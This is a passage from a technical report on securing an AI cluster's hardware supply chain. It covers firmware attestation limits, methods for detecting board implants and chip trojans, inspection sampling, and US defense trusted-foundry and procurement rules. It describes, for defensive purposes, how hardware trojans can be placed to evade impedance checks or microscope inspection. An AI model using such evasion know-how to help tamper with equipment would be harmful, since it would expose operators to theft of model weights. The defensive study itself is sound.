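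Some flaws in the same processor may not require physical access. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that someone with administrator access to the server could exploit, potentially to run their own code. Operators should therefore set a minimum firmware version for the Security Processor as well as for the BMC.

### Blackwell's reliance on the host processor

A weakness in the host processor can also affect the accelerators beside it. Blackwell's memory isolation keeps the host from reading the accelerator's memory, and its code verification limits what the accelerator runs. Thiergart and colleagues judge that both protections depend on the host processor's confidential mode and are not controlled by the accelerator itself. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

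The consequences are more serious for protecting a running model than for accepting a delivery. An accelerator holds its own identity key and signs its own measurements, so a compromised host can't pass off a counterfeit as genuine. But the host might forward the challenge to a different accelerator, as in TEE.fail, or wait until the check is over and then send the accelerator unapproved code.

The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that can block the host's access to their memory, regardless of what software the host is running. It cites Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as evidence that this is possible. A buyer can't add the feature during commissioning. Thiergart and colleagues say such hardware takes years to develop, and they want AI companies to approach chipmakers while the architecture can still be changed.

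### If the manufacturer is dishonest or compromised

Nvidia creates the accelerator's identity key, signs its certificate, writes its firmware and publishes the firmware's expected hashes. It also runs the revocation service and, if the operator uses the cloud verifier, decides whether the accelerator passes. Attestation therefore compares an Nvidia product only with Nvidia's description of it, so malicious code added to the firmware before Nvidia signs it would pass, as with BMC firmware.

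Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. Attestation therefore couldn't have settled China's questions about the H20.

Someone who has stolen one of the manufacturer's keys is easier to stop, and how much damage they could do depends on the key:

- With the key for signing firmware, a thief could make altered firmware that accelerators accept. Its hash would not be among the published reference values, so attestation should still catch it.
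- With the key for signing reference values as well, the thief could produce a matching list, but would have to get the operator to use it.
- With a key for certifying devices, the thief could make a counterfeit accelerator look genuine. The revocation service would help only after the manufacturer noticed the theft.

An operator can reduce its dependence on the manufacturer by running the comparison itself and keeping dated copies of the reference values. If several operators compared their copies, they could spot values made for a single customer. Independent reviews and public logs like those available for BMC firmware would also help, but Gu and colleagues note that most of the parts involved in Nvidia's confidential mode are closed, so outsiders can review only what Nvidia discloses.

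The operator can also limit what a backdoored accelerator could do. The SL5 draft requires hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the area where the model weights are stored. With a cap of one megabit per second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, even if the theft used all the capacity and nobody noticed. The cap works no matter who made the accelerator, provided that the device enforcing it comes from a manufacturer the operator has better reason to trust. It would not stop a backdoor designed to spoil a training run.

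## Can inspection find an added component or a malicious chip?

Attestation covers firmware, so a tray can pass it with an extra part soldered to its board or a changed circuit inside one of its chips. Finding either requires examining the hardware, which is much easier for boards than for chips. *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, reports that the features an attacker must change on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. A board also has at most thousands of components, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors.

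In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union intercepted electric typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and hid electronics in them to record and transmit keystrokes. *5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022), a report for NIST that recounts the case, warns that hardware tampering can be difficult to detect and that often the only remedy is to replace expensive equipment.

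### Photographs and X-rays of boards

Examiners usually compare a delivered board with a known-good sample, a board of the same version that they have reason to trust. A technician photographs both under the same lighting, and software aligns the pictures and marks the differences. An ordinary camera captures colors, textures, logos and part markings quickly and cheaply.

A camera can't see underneath a chip, but X-ray images can show the copper tracks that connect the parts, the inside of components and anything hidden between the board's layers. Harrison and colleagues consider cameras and X-ray the most mature imaging methods for this work.

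In *Computer Vision for Hardware Trojan Detection on a PCB*, Piliposyan and Khursheed (2022) used a neural network to compare photographs from a low-cost camera. On average, it classified boards with added parts correctly 95.6% of the time. The added parts covered between 4 and 280 square millimeters, so the result doesn't apply to smaller ones. The photographs were also taken inside a photographic tent, where the light is more even than in most loading docks.

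Even with 95.6% accuracy, the method could produce about 1,109 false alarms if it checked one board in each of the example cluster's 25,200 compute trays. This estimate assumes that it would wrongly flag 4.4% of genuine boards. The published accuracy figure is for boards with added parts, so it doesn't give the actual rate for genuine ones.

Compute trays are also awkward to photograph because metal plates that carry coolant cover the hottest chips. Removing the plates could damage the tray or cause a leak later. An operator could ask the board's manufacturer to photograph every board before fitting the plates, but those photos wouldn't show changes made to the tray afterward.

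### Measuring a board's impedance

An implant usually needs power, and connecting it to the board's power supply slightly changes the supply's electrical behavior. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, looked for altered boards by measuring impedance, which is how strongly a circuit opposes alternating current at a given frequency. Their method works as follows:

1. With the board switched off, choose several measuring points, or ports, on its power network.
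2. Send in a signal and sweep its frequency from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz. This gives a curve of impedance against frequency.
3. Repeat for every port and every pair of ports. With n ports there are n(n + 1)/2 curves, so five ports give 15.
4. Calculate how far the curves lie from those of several genuine boards. If the distance is larger than the normal differences among genuine boards, treat the board as suspicious.

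Zhu and colleagues made five genuine copies of the Arduino Due, a small hobbyist board, and five copies with malicious circuits added. Using three or five ports, they identified every altered board with no false alarms. With one port, accuracy ranged from 62% to 91%, depending on the port. They also distinguished three counterfeit Intel network cards from three genuine ones. This worked even when the card was plugged into a computer and the probe touched only the computer's main board, so an inspector might not have to remove every card.

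These experiments were small. None of the five genuine boards caused a false alarm, but with so few boards, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). The most complicated board tested was a desktop computer's motherboard, with six layers and hundreds of components, and a GB200 compute tray is much harder to inspect.

An attacker who knew about the method could also try to evade it. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues placed an added part where it barely disturbed the power supply, and single-port measurements taken elsewhere on the board detected it little better than chance. Measuring between two ports on either side of the part worked better. They acknowledge that an implant with its own power source could evade the check entirely, though they expect most such devices to be large enough to see.

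An operator can also measure how much power a board uses while it runs. *Investigation into Detection of Hardware Trojans on Printed Circuit Boards* describes a method that reached an F1-score of 99% in simulations with an implant drawing 15 milliwatts. A score that high requires finding nearly all the implants with few false alarms. Measurements on a prototype board differed from the simulations by an average of 5.9%. A rack in the example cluster draws about eight million times as much power as that implant, so sensors would have to monitor individual supply lines on each board, and an operator can't easily add such sensors to a finished tray.

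### When two genuine boards differ

Manufacturers often buy equivalent parts from several suppliers and switch between them when one runs short, so two genuine boards with the same model number can have different components. Zhu and colleagues bought seven new desktop main boards of the same model, four from one production line and three from another. Their measurements separated the two groups perfectly, and they traced the difference to a single transistor. When they swapped that transistor between boards, the measured curves swapped too.

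They treated one production line as counterfeit for the experiment and counted this result as a success. The result shows that the method is sensitive, but both versions were legitimate, so a real acceptance test would have rejected three good boards.

The same thing happened with a more expensive development board. Two genuine boards had main chips from the 33rd week of 2020, and a third had one from the 21st week. One of the first two was closer in impedance to a board with a recycled chip than to the third genuine board. No single threshold could separate genuine from altered boards without errors.

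It helps to have known-good samples from each batch. In a test with 39 boards from three vendors, Zhu and colleagues found that one vendor's boards came from two batches that looked the same but measured differently. Once they treated the batches as separate groups, three ports and four sample boards per group were enough to classify the boards reliably. If the example cluster's trays came from three factories and each factory used two versions of a board, an operator following this approach would need 24 trusted samples, four for each combination of factory and version.

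Trusted samples are hard to get. The manufacturer can supply them, but they don't help if its own production line is compromised, as in the disputed Supermicro allegations. An operator could buy a few trays through a separate channel that an attacker is unlikely to know about. It could also take one board apart and trace its circuits, which is slow.

*Parasitic Circus* (2024) tries to avoid the need for a sample by comparing a board's measured impedance with a computer simulation of the design. The researchers measured a board with different numbers of capacitors, the small parts that steady its voltage, and compared each result with six simulations. The closest simulation was the right one in five of six cases, but the board with seven capacitors matched the simulation for five better than the one for seven. The simulation also requires the parts' electrical values, which even their vendors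 may not know precisely.

An operator can also look for outliers among the 25,200 trays, as with firmware measurements. Technicians would group the trays by board version and production date, compare the trays within each group, and ask the manufacturer to explain any that differ. If the difference is due to an approved substitution, the manufacturer should be able to produce a record of it.

An operator can't use any of the published detection rates to estimate how many implants this process would catch. Harrison and colleagues found that most researchers test their methods on their own examples, and knew of no comprehensive study of how much genuine boards vary. Booth and colleagues recommended developing standard test samples with known properties, which different laboratories could measure to compare their results.

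### Protecting the connections instead

Harrison and colleagues argue that designers should rely first on cryptography and use inspection for what cryptography doesn't cover. Encrypting and authenticating the traffic between two chips protects it from both an implant on the wire and an altered optical module. The implant's size and location on the board then hardly matter, because an attacker who wants the data has to tamper with a chip, which is much more difficult.

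This is a good reason to require encrypted connections when buying equipment, although attackers can sometimes extract secrets from encrypted traffic, as in TEE.fail. Encryption also can't protect simple parts such as voltage regulators, so those still need inspection.

### Testing a chip without opening it

A board can match its design and still carry an altered chip. The first way to look for one is to feed the chip inputs and check its outputs, as chipmakers already do to find manufacturing defects. This works poorly against a hardware trojan because the attacker can make it respond only to a rare input. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, trying every value at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

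The extra circuitry in a hardware trojan uses a little power and can slow signals that pass through it. Examiners can therefore look for a trojan by comparing a chip's power use or signal delays with those of trusted chips. Unlike an ordinary functional test, this doesn't always require triggering the trojan. However, even genuine chips from the same wafer differ slightly, and a trojan's effect can be smaller than those differences.

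Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) designed backdoors that change only two or three cells in a chip (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*). A cell is a standard block of a few transistors that performs a simple logical operation, and a large chip contains a huge number of them. The researchers didn't test power or timing measurements, but expected that such small changes would be very difficult to detect that way. These measurements may work better against a larger trojan.

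### Comparing a chip with its design

A more direct method is to open the chip and photograph its circuits. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports how well this worked on four real chips. They came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer manufacturing generations, where smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips.

According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one team instead made ten small changes to each design file. The other team then had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were.

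The second team milled and etched away silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layers were visible, then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the design file and cut out an image of each cell. It then searched for cells where the design had only filler, and for cells that looked different from others with the same label.

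| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

In total, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometer chip, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. The university suggested that a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips would improve the results.

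The study is strong evidence that the method can find small changes on small, older chips, but accelerators are much larger. At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometer chip, imaging 800 square millimeters, roughly the size of a large accelerator die, would take about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years. At the same rate of false alarms, people would have to review about 300,000 cells. Faster microscopes would reduce the time, but current accelerators have much smaller features than the chips in the study and would need sharper images.

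The examiner also needs the design file. Nvidia is unlikely to give a customer the complete layout of its newest accelerator, so Nvidia would probably have to make the comparison itself or hire a laboratory it trusts. The pictures also covered only the lowest layers, so they wouldn't have shown a change confined to the wiring above.

### What the microscope can miss

All three missed changes were on the newest chip, and it wasn't clear whether the images were too poor or the cells too similar. Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to find out. They compared the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged many copies of each type of cell to reduce noise. Their method found every change in the original test and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips.

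The original changes were random, but a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues scored the similarity of via patterns in cells that have the same width but different functions, with 1 meaning a complete match. Most pairs were easy to distinguish, with average scores of 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the newest. But five pairs on the 28-nanometer chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 90- and 40-nanometer chips.

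To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed versions of a small processor in which a few swapped cells disabled an important security check. They didn't manufacture these versions, but most of the cells were already in the published images, so they could judge what a microscope would show. Better pictures of the same kind might not help much, since the cells have nearly the same shape. Chip designers could avoid using pairs of cells that look so alike, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would have little effect on the chip's area or speed. An operator can't make that change after buying the chip, though a large customer might be able to ask for it in the next one.

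In 2013, researchers described trojans that are even harder to see because they change only a chip's doping, not the shapes of its transistors and wires. Manufacturers dope silicon by adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. Special microscope techniques can reveal differences in doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect good images of a whole chip's doping to be costly and difficult to get.

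In 2016, researchers presented an analog trojan called A2. It relies on a gradual build-up of electrical charge, so it needs very little circuitry and can stay dormant during ordinary tests. Unlike a doping change, it adds circuitry to the layout, but an examiner would have to find it among millions or billions of genuine parts. *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing a chip's wires so that tampering leaves evidence. This defense too has to be in the design before the factory makes the chip.

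### X-rays of intact chips

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so an operator cannot use it to examine an accelerator and then install it. In theory, X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-ray pictures, would leave the chip usable. But according to Dorschel and colleagues, current X-ray and infrared methods either have limited resolution or need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

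Imaging one layer of an 800-square-millimeter die would require 8 trillion pixels if each pixel covered a square 10 nanometers wide. At a million pixels a second, that would take about 93 days. A modern chip has many layers, and the cluster has 100,800 accelerators.

Ordinary X-ray equipment can still show whether a packaged chip contains dies of the expected size and number, which would catch a crude counterfeit, but it can't show whether someone has changed the transistors.

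### How many trays to inspect

Since opening every tray is rarely practical, most operators would inspect a random sample. The chance of including at least one altered tray depends on the number of trays delivered (N), the number altered (D) and the number inspected (n):

P(detect) = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n trays from N. C(N − D, n) is the number of ways to choose only unaltered trays, so the fraction is the chance of missing every altered tray. With 10 trays, 2 of them altered, there are 120 ways to choose 3, and 56 of those include no altered tray. The chance of detection is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

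For the example cluster's 25,200 compute trays, and assuming that inspectors always recognize an altered one, a 95% chance of detection requires these samples:

| Altered trays | Share of the delivery | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,520 | 10% | 29 |
| 252 | 1% | About 300 |
| 25 | 0.1% | About 2,845 |
| 6 | 0.02% | About 9,900 |
| 1 | 0.004% | 23,940 |

If a counterfeiter puts cheap parts in every tenth tray, inspecting 29 trays gives the operator a 95% chance of finding an affected one. But a spy may need to tamper with only one tray. To have the same chance of finding it, the operator has to inspect 95% of the delivery, and might as well inspect all of it.

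Inspectors also miss some altered trays. If they recognized an altered tray only 80% of the time, 2,845 inspections would find at least one of the 25 about 91% of the time instead of 95%. If only one tray were altered, the chance of finding it would be at most 80%, even if they opened every tray.

The operator should choose the sample at random after delivery and keep the choice secret until inspection. If an integrator's employee knows which trays inspectors will open, the calculation no longer holds. Other evidence, such as shipping records, can narrow the search. Suppose the trays arrive in 100 shipments of 252, and the tracking record for one truck shows an unexplained six-hour stop. Inspecting all 252 trays from that truck would take less than a tenth of the work of inspecting the 2,845-tray sample. It would catch even a single altered tray if the tampering happened during that stop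 and inspectors could recognize it.

### What a destroyed chip shows about the others

Destructive tests have to rely on small samples. If a laboratory took apart ten of the 100,800 accelerators and found no trojans, the operator could conclude, at the 95% confidence level, only that fewer than about 26% of the accelerators contained one. This assumes random selection and a method that always finds the trojan.

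If an attacker changed a mask, every chip made with it has the same trojan. Destroying and imaging one chip could therefore reveal the trojan, if the change shows up in the images.

The cluster will never use the chips that the laboratory examined most thoroughly, and the chips the operator keeps may come from a different mask or production run. Someone at a packaging plant could also substitute a few altered chips in an otherwise clean batch. A clean result makes widespread tampering less likely, but it can't clear any particular chip.

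### Watching a closed trial run

The operator may still detect an implant that inspectors miss once it becomes active. Before loading any valuable model, the operator can disconnect the cluster from outside networks, run test jobs and record all the traffic, including traffic on the BMCs' separate network. Test jobs produce predictable traffic, so an attempt to contact an unfamiliar address should stand out more than it would in normal service. The recording equipment should come from a different supplier, because an altered switch could leave its own messages out of its log.

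A trial run is most likely to catch simple implants that try to contact an outside server soon after power-up. Some may first check for an internet connection, so the operator can set up a decoy server that answers such requests, although a careful attacker might recognize it.

Even a longer trial can miss an implant. The NSA's beacon in Syria took several months to call back. If an implant transmitted once, at a random time in its first 180 days, a 14-day trial would have about an 8% chance of catching it. An implant might also wait for an outside command or a particular kind of workload, and then even a very long trial would not be certain to trigger it.

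Radio monitoring has the same limitation, since a receiver can only pick up a device while it is transmitting. The trackers that Reuters reported in AI server shipments would have had to transmit their location at some point, so a radio check at the loading dock might find devices like them. Thousands of running servers produce a lot of radio noise, so it is easier to test a few trays at a time in a shielded room.

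A dormant implant may activate long after commissioning, so the operator should leave the monitoring in place. The operator can also block the routes an implant would need to communicate. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires radio shielding, with shielded enclosures for racks that process the most sensitive models, in addition to the ban on external network connections. These measures would make it very difficult for an implant to send anything out or receive a command, but it could still corrupt a training run or shut down its tray on a preset date.

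## What do the Trusted Foundry program and other defense chip rules show?

A buyer who can't find a malicious change in a finished chip can try to control who makes the chip. The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has done this since 2004 for some chips in weapons and intelligence systems. Its experience is probably the best guide to whether an AI operator could buy trusted chips. The comparison is imperfect because the department mostly wanted small numbers of custom chips, while a cluster needs many copies of a commercial one.

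### The contract with IBM

The Department of Defense once supported its own chip factory, but it became too expensive and shut down, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. The department's report to Congress, *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), traces the replacement to October 2003, when the deputy secretary of defense asked for a plan to secure custom chips. In 2004 the department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry program with a contract for IBM to make the chips. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes IBM as the only US-based company that could then meet the government's need for trusted leading-edge chips.

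IBM's factory also served commercial customers, which kept the price down. The Defense Science Board said a state-of-the-art factory has to start about 500 wafers a day, round slices of silicon that each hold many copies of a chip, to keep its processes stable. At several thousand dollars per wafer, running the factory costs about $1 billion a year, and building it costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Military orders were far too small to justify that cost, so in 2017 the board advised the Defense Department to work with a commercial factory instead of building its own.

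### What accreditation requires

IBM made the most advanced chips. For older types, the Defense Department began accrediting other suppliers in 2006 through the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA). DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* page lists the services it accredits, which run from design and mask making through fabrication, packaging and testing, and brokers can be accredited too. A chip that passes only through accredited companies therefore has a recorded history from design to final test.

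DMEA assesses a company's people and processes. Chesebrough (2024), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, a presentation for accredited suppliers, lists the main requirements:

- The sites and staff need government security clearances.
- The company needs a chain-of-custody plan, with written procedures and records.
- It needs systems for managing quality and tracking changes to its products.
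- It has to control its manufacturing processes and undergo internal and external audits.

An earlier presentation by Chesebrough adds logs of materials and personnel, and "line-of-sight monitoring", which presumably means someone keeps the material in view. According to I-Connect007, DMEA audits the procedures and a separate defense agency inspects the building and its security.

These controls make tampering harder for foundry staff, mask makers and packaging workers. But clearances are based on people's backgrounds, and a cleared employee could still make a malicious change. The Defense Science Board also warned that someone could alter the design files or masks before they reached the trusted factory. The factory would then produce the altered chip, and there would be no gaps in the custody records.

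It is hard to tell how many attacks the program has prevented. The board saw incidents that may have been failed attempts to insert something malicious into critical weapons systems, but could not say whether such attempts were common.

### Few chips fall under the rule

The department's main rule is DoD Instruction 5200.44, issued in 2012. It requires the managers of critical military and intelligence systems to identify the components a mission depends on, have intelligence analysts assess those components' suppliers, and choose protections. By July 2014 the Defense Intelligence Agency had completed more than 1,678 of these assessments.

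The instruction requires an accredited supplier only for chips that are "custom-designed, custom-manufactured, or tailored" for a specific military use. The requirement doesn't cover a standard processor from a catalog, even if it is used in a missile. In 2017 the Defense Science Board estimated that the department bought less than 1% of the world's application-specific chips, which are designed for one particular job, and an even smaller share of standard electronics. The Trusted Foundry program covered only some of these purchases, so it applied to a very small part of the market.

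If the Department of Defense bought the example cluster, this rule would probably not require a trusted supplier for any of the 100,800 accelerators, because Nvidia sells the same model to other customers. The department might still have to assess the risk and protect the accelerators in other ways, much as a private operator would.

### When IBM sold its factories

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip-making business to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners, and the transfer went through in July 2015. By then the department had 63 other trusted suppliers, 15 of which could fabricate chips, but Mak testified that none offered leading-edge technology that met its needs. Industry officials told the GAO that defense contractors had made little use of these suppliers for the same reason.

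Mak said the department had planned for malicious content getting into its chips and for secrets leaking, but not for losing its only advanced supplier. The Defense Science Board had called for urgent action on chip supply ten years earlier. The GAO found no near-term alternative to IBM's factories. In testimony dated the same day, Gudger (2015) said the department was still working on a long-term strategy.

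GlobalFoundries kept supplying the Defense Department, so the worst outcome didn't happen. Janes, a defense publication, reported that a later agreement was the third between them, after two ten-year agreements. The number of accredited suppliers also grew, from the 72 reported at a 2016 National Academies workshop to the 78 that I-Connect007 later counted.

The program's manufacturing technology fell further behind commercial chipmaking. According to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023), the accreditation of GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta, New York, included its 12-nanometer process. That year, TSMC made Nvidia's data-center accelerators with a process in the 5-nanometer family, about three generations ahead. GlobalFoundries had announced in 2018 that it would stop developing a 7-nanometer process, so it had no plan to catch up.

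In 2015 the GAO applied the term "leading-edge" to any chip with features of 90 nanometers or smaller, when new smartphones already contained 14-nanometer chips. A 12-nanometer chip works well in a radar or a radio, but it would make a very poor AI accelerator because it would need much more power and silicon for the same work.

### From trusted factories to evidence about each chip

In 2017 the Defense Science Board recommended that the Defense Department find a way to use advanced commercial chip factories without relying "exclusively on trust". It argued that the newest masks and wafers are so difficult to make that even a sophisticated adversary is unlikely to alter them successfully, so the risk of tampering at a foreign factory might be low enough to accept. The board worried more that the factory would steal the design.

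An AI operator has little reason to care whether a factory worker learns how Nvidia's accelerator works, although Nvidia does. The operator cares whether someone alters the chip, which the board considered the smaller danger. The board's view is encouraging, but it was an expert judgment, not a test result. Someone could also put a tiny change, like those in Dorschel and colleagues' backdoors, into the design files before the difficult manufacturing begins.

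The department's newer approach is called "zero trust" and "quantifiable assurance". Zero trust here means treating every supplier, even an accredited one, as a possible source of tampering. Quantifiable assurance means collecting evidence about the chips themselves during design, manufacture and testing, then using it to estimate the probability that someone has altered them. The evidence might include comparisons of the design files before and after each step, electrical measurements, and microscope images of sample chips. Chesebrough's earlier presentation already listed "Quantifiably Assured Manufacturing" among the Trusted Foundry program's benefits, so the new approach has not simply replaced the old one.

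The estimate depends on its assumptions. Suppose three checks each catch 80% of altered chips. If their mistakes are independent, an altered chip has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. But if all three compare the chip with the same design file, and someone has altered that file, a chip with the same alteration will pass every time. The published detection rates for chip inspection come from small experiments, so a precise figure for an accelerator would be highly suspect.

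#### Split manufacturing

Split manufacturing lets a chip designer use a factory without fully trusting it. An advanced factory makes the transistors, and a second factory adds the wiring that connects them. Workers at the first factory can't easily tell what a given transistor is for, so they have trouble stealing the design or choosing a useful place for a trojan. Workers at the second factory see much more, so that factory must be highly trusted, but wiring equipment costs less, so a trusted company can more easily afford it.

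IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, studied this idea in a program called Trusted Integrated Chips. The Defense Science Board considered the method promising, but in 2017 it was still asking IARPA and its military counterpart, DARPA, to demonstrate a fully capable version.

The method seems less suited to accelerators than to secret military chips. A factory would probably recognize Nvidia's accelerator from the size of the order and the repeated blocks of circuitry. The method might still offer some protection, because the factory would have trouble finding a specific security check without the wiring. But Nvidia would have to find a second factory able to work on such advanced wafers, and would risk damaging them in transit.

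The board also recommended field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the buyer loads after manufacture, so people at the factory don't know what the chips will do. An AI rack already contains programmable logic chips for control functions, but they are far too slow and power-hungry to replace its accelerators.

#### Authentication tags

DARPA's SHIELD program, which began in 2014, aimed to make a tag that a manufacturer could put inside an ordinary chip's package. The tag was meant to be a piece of silicon 0.1 millimeters on each side that cost less than one cent. An inspector would hold a probe close to the chip, send the tag a challenge and check its encrypted reply. Sensors in the tag would also record any attempt to tamper with it.

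A tag like this could expose a recycled or relabeled part, but not a trojan that was in the chip before the manufacturer attached the tag. It adds little to accelerators because they already have their own private keys. It would be more useful on cheap parts that can't sign anything, such as the voltage regulators on a compute tray.

#### Secure Enclave

The most ambitious attempt to catch up with commercial chips is Secure Enclave, a program to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for the US government. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for it. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10%, paid for partly with money from the Secure Enclave award. Intel said it would still meet its obligations under the program.

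Intel runs advanced factories in Arizona, so Secure Enclave could narrow the gap that opened when IBM left the business. But the government would again depend heavily on one company, and Intel's chip-making business was losing billions of dollars a year when Intel won the award. The program doesn't help buyers of Nvidia accelerators unless Nvidia has Intel make the chips. An AI operator planning a cluster in 2026 can't rely on Secure Enclave in a purchase contract, because the capacity is promised to the government.

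### Clauses on counterfeit parts

Most of the department's electronics don't come from trusted foundries, so it also relies on contract clauses. Two clauses in the defense supplement to the federal purchasing rules concern counterfeit electronic parts. One requires larger contractors to have a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits. The other requires contractors to buy parts from the original manufacturer or an authorized supplier when possible. If a part is no longer available from either, the contractor may use another supplier it has vetted, but is then responsible for the part's authenticity.

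Contractors have 60 days to report a counterfeit after becoming aware of it, but only 72 hours to report some cyberattacks. The Defense Science Board found many signs that contractors reported counterfeits slowly and that some tried to avoid reporting them at all. A supplier that expects to lose its contract for admitting a mistake has a reason to keep quiet. The board recommended removing disincentives to reporting.

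Protection also weakened once equipment was in service. Managers might vet the original suppliers carefully, but those who later bought spare parts routinely switched to whichever supplier won the bidding. When a part was found to be bad, the department had no general way to find every weapons system that used it. The Army had built a partial solution, a database that linked more than 250,000 parts to larger assemblies and weapons.

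The board recommended that the department acquire authentic reference parts and write contracts that oblige the supplier to help compare suspect parts with them. The same approach would suit an AI operator well. It could ask for these terms before it buys 1,400 racks, because it will have much less leverage after it has paid and found something odd on a circuit board.

### The 2025 memo on commercial equipment

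In 2025 the Defense Department issued a memo on supply-chain risk in off-the-shelf information technology, the category closest to AI servers. ComplianceForge's *DoD ICT-SCRM Requirements* (2025) reproduces one of the memo's attachments. ComplianceForge sells compliance documents, so a contractor should work from the original.

According to that copy, vendors have to document and monitor where a system's components come from and ensure that the components are genuine. The department's offices should review their suppliers and have a program to resist and detect tampering. Before a system gets its security authorization, the offices should also collect an inventory of its hardware and software, along with any device certifications.

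Nearly all of this would suit an AI cluster, and an operator that already collects platform certificates would have some of the paperwork. But the attachment sets out few technical tests. An office could comply with an inventory that the vendor typed by hand, which is much weaker evidence than signed reports from the components.

### The ban on certain Chinese chips

Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023 takes the simpler approach of restricting purchases by chip manufacturer. From December 23, 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, a contract chipmaker, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The government can add other companies with ties to certain foreign governments.

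The details come from the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed rule from the agencies that write federal purchasing regulations. The council published it on February 17 and took comments until April 20. It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Under the proposal, a company that sells electronics to the government would proceed as follows:

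1. It makes a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products, using government lists, manufacturers' websites and its own suppliers.
2. It certifies with its offer that the products contain no banned chips. If it knows of one, it discloses the chip so that the agency can consider an exception or a waiver.
3. If it discovers or suspects a banned chip after winning the contract, it reports this within 72 hours. The law would have allowed up to 60 days for some of these reports.
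4. It puts the same requirements into its subcontracts for electronics.

A supplier that reports a banned chip in another company's product would not face civil liability for doing so, and the report alone could not disqualify the supplier from future contracts. This would remove some of the disincentives that the Defense Science Board had criticized in the rules on counterfeits.

Under the rule, a single cheap YMTC memory chip on a network card could make a whole server ineligible for federal purchase. The National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips Unpacking Proposed Section 5949 Supply Chain Ban* points out that the rule would cover even very small purchases and off-the-shelf products. Some companies that commented on an earlier notice objected that such parts can enter a product at almost every stage of manufacture. The council proposed an exception until December 23, 2028, for commercial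 products with no alternative source, and agencies can keep the equipment they already have.

The inquiry relies on paperwork and doesn't require anyone to open a device, so a chip with a false label could get through. The ban also uses the manufacturer's nationality as a proxy for tampering. This may be reasonable if the buyer fears that a foreign government controls the manufacturer, but it doesn't show whether someone altered a particular chip. Someone could also have altered a chip from an approved factory.

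The rule would not apply to a private AI operator buying for its own use, but the operator might still benefit from it. Certain chip companies with federal contracts would have to tell their other customers about banned chips in their products. Suppliers that trace their chips for the government would also have records that a private buyer could ask to see.

A separate list, the Department of War's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, could affect the cluster's network. According to Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026), the department added Zhongji Innolight, a large manufacturer of optical modules for data centers, in June 2026. Less than a month later, a ban on buying goods and services from listed companies took effect. The ban applies to the department's purchases, but a private operator with defense contracts would be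 wise to check who made its optical modules.

### Where accelerators come from

None of the department's arrangements covers the factories that matter most to an AI operator. TSMC has made the main dies for Nvidia's accelerators mostly in Taiwan. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell dies from TSMC's factory in Arizona, so TSMC can make dies of the GB200's generation in the US. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan then for the advanced packaging that joins the dies to their memory. The packaging company Amkor was building a plant in Arizona but did not expect to start production until early 2028.

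Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have supplied most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators. Micron is American but has made much of its high-bandwidth memory in Asia. An accelerator with dies made in Arizona could therefore contain Korean memory and be packaged in Taiwan.

A factory's location is also weak evidence of its controls. To match the Trusted Foundry program, a plant in Arizona would still need cleared staff, custody records and outside audits. A plant in Taiwan couldn't simply copy the American rules, because the US government generally gives security clearances only to its own citizens.

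### Could an AI company use the program?

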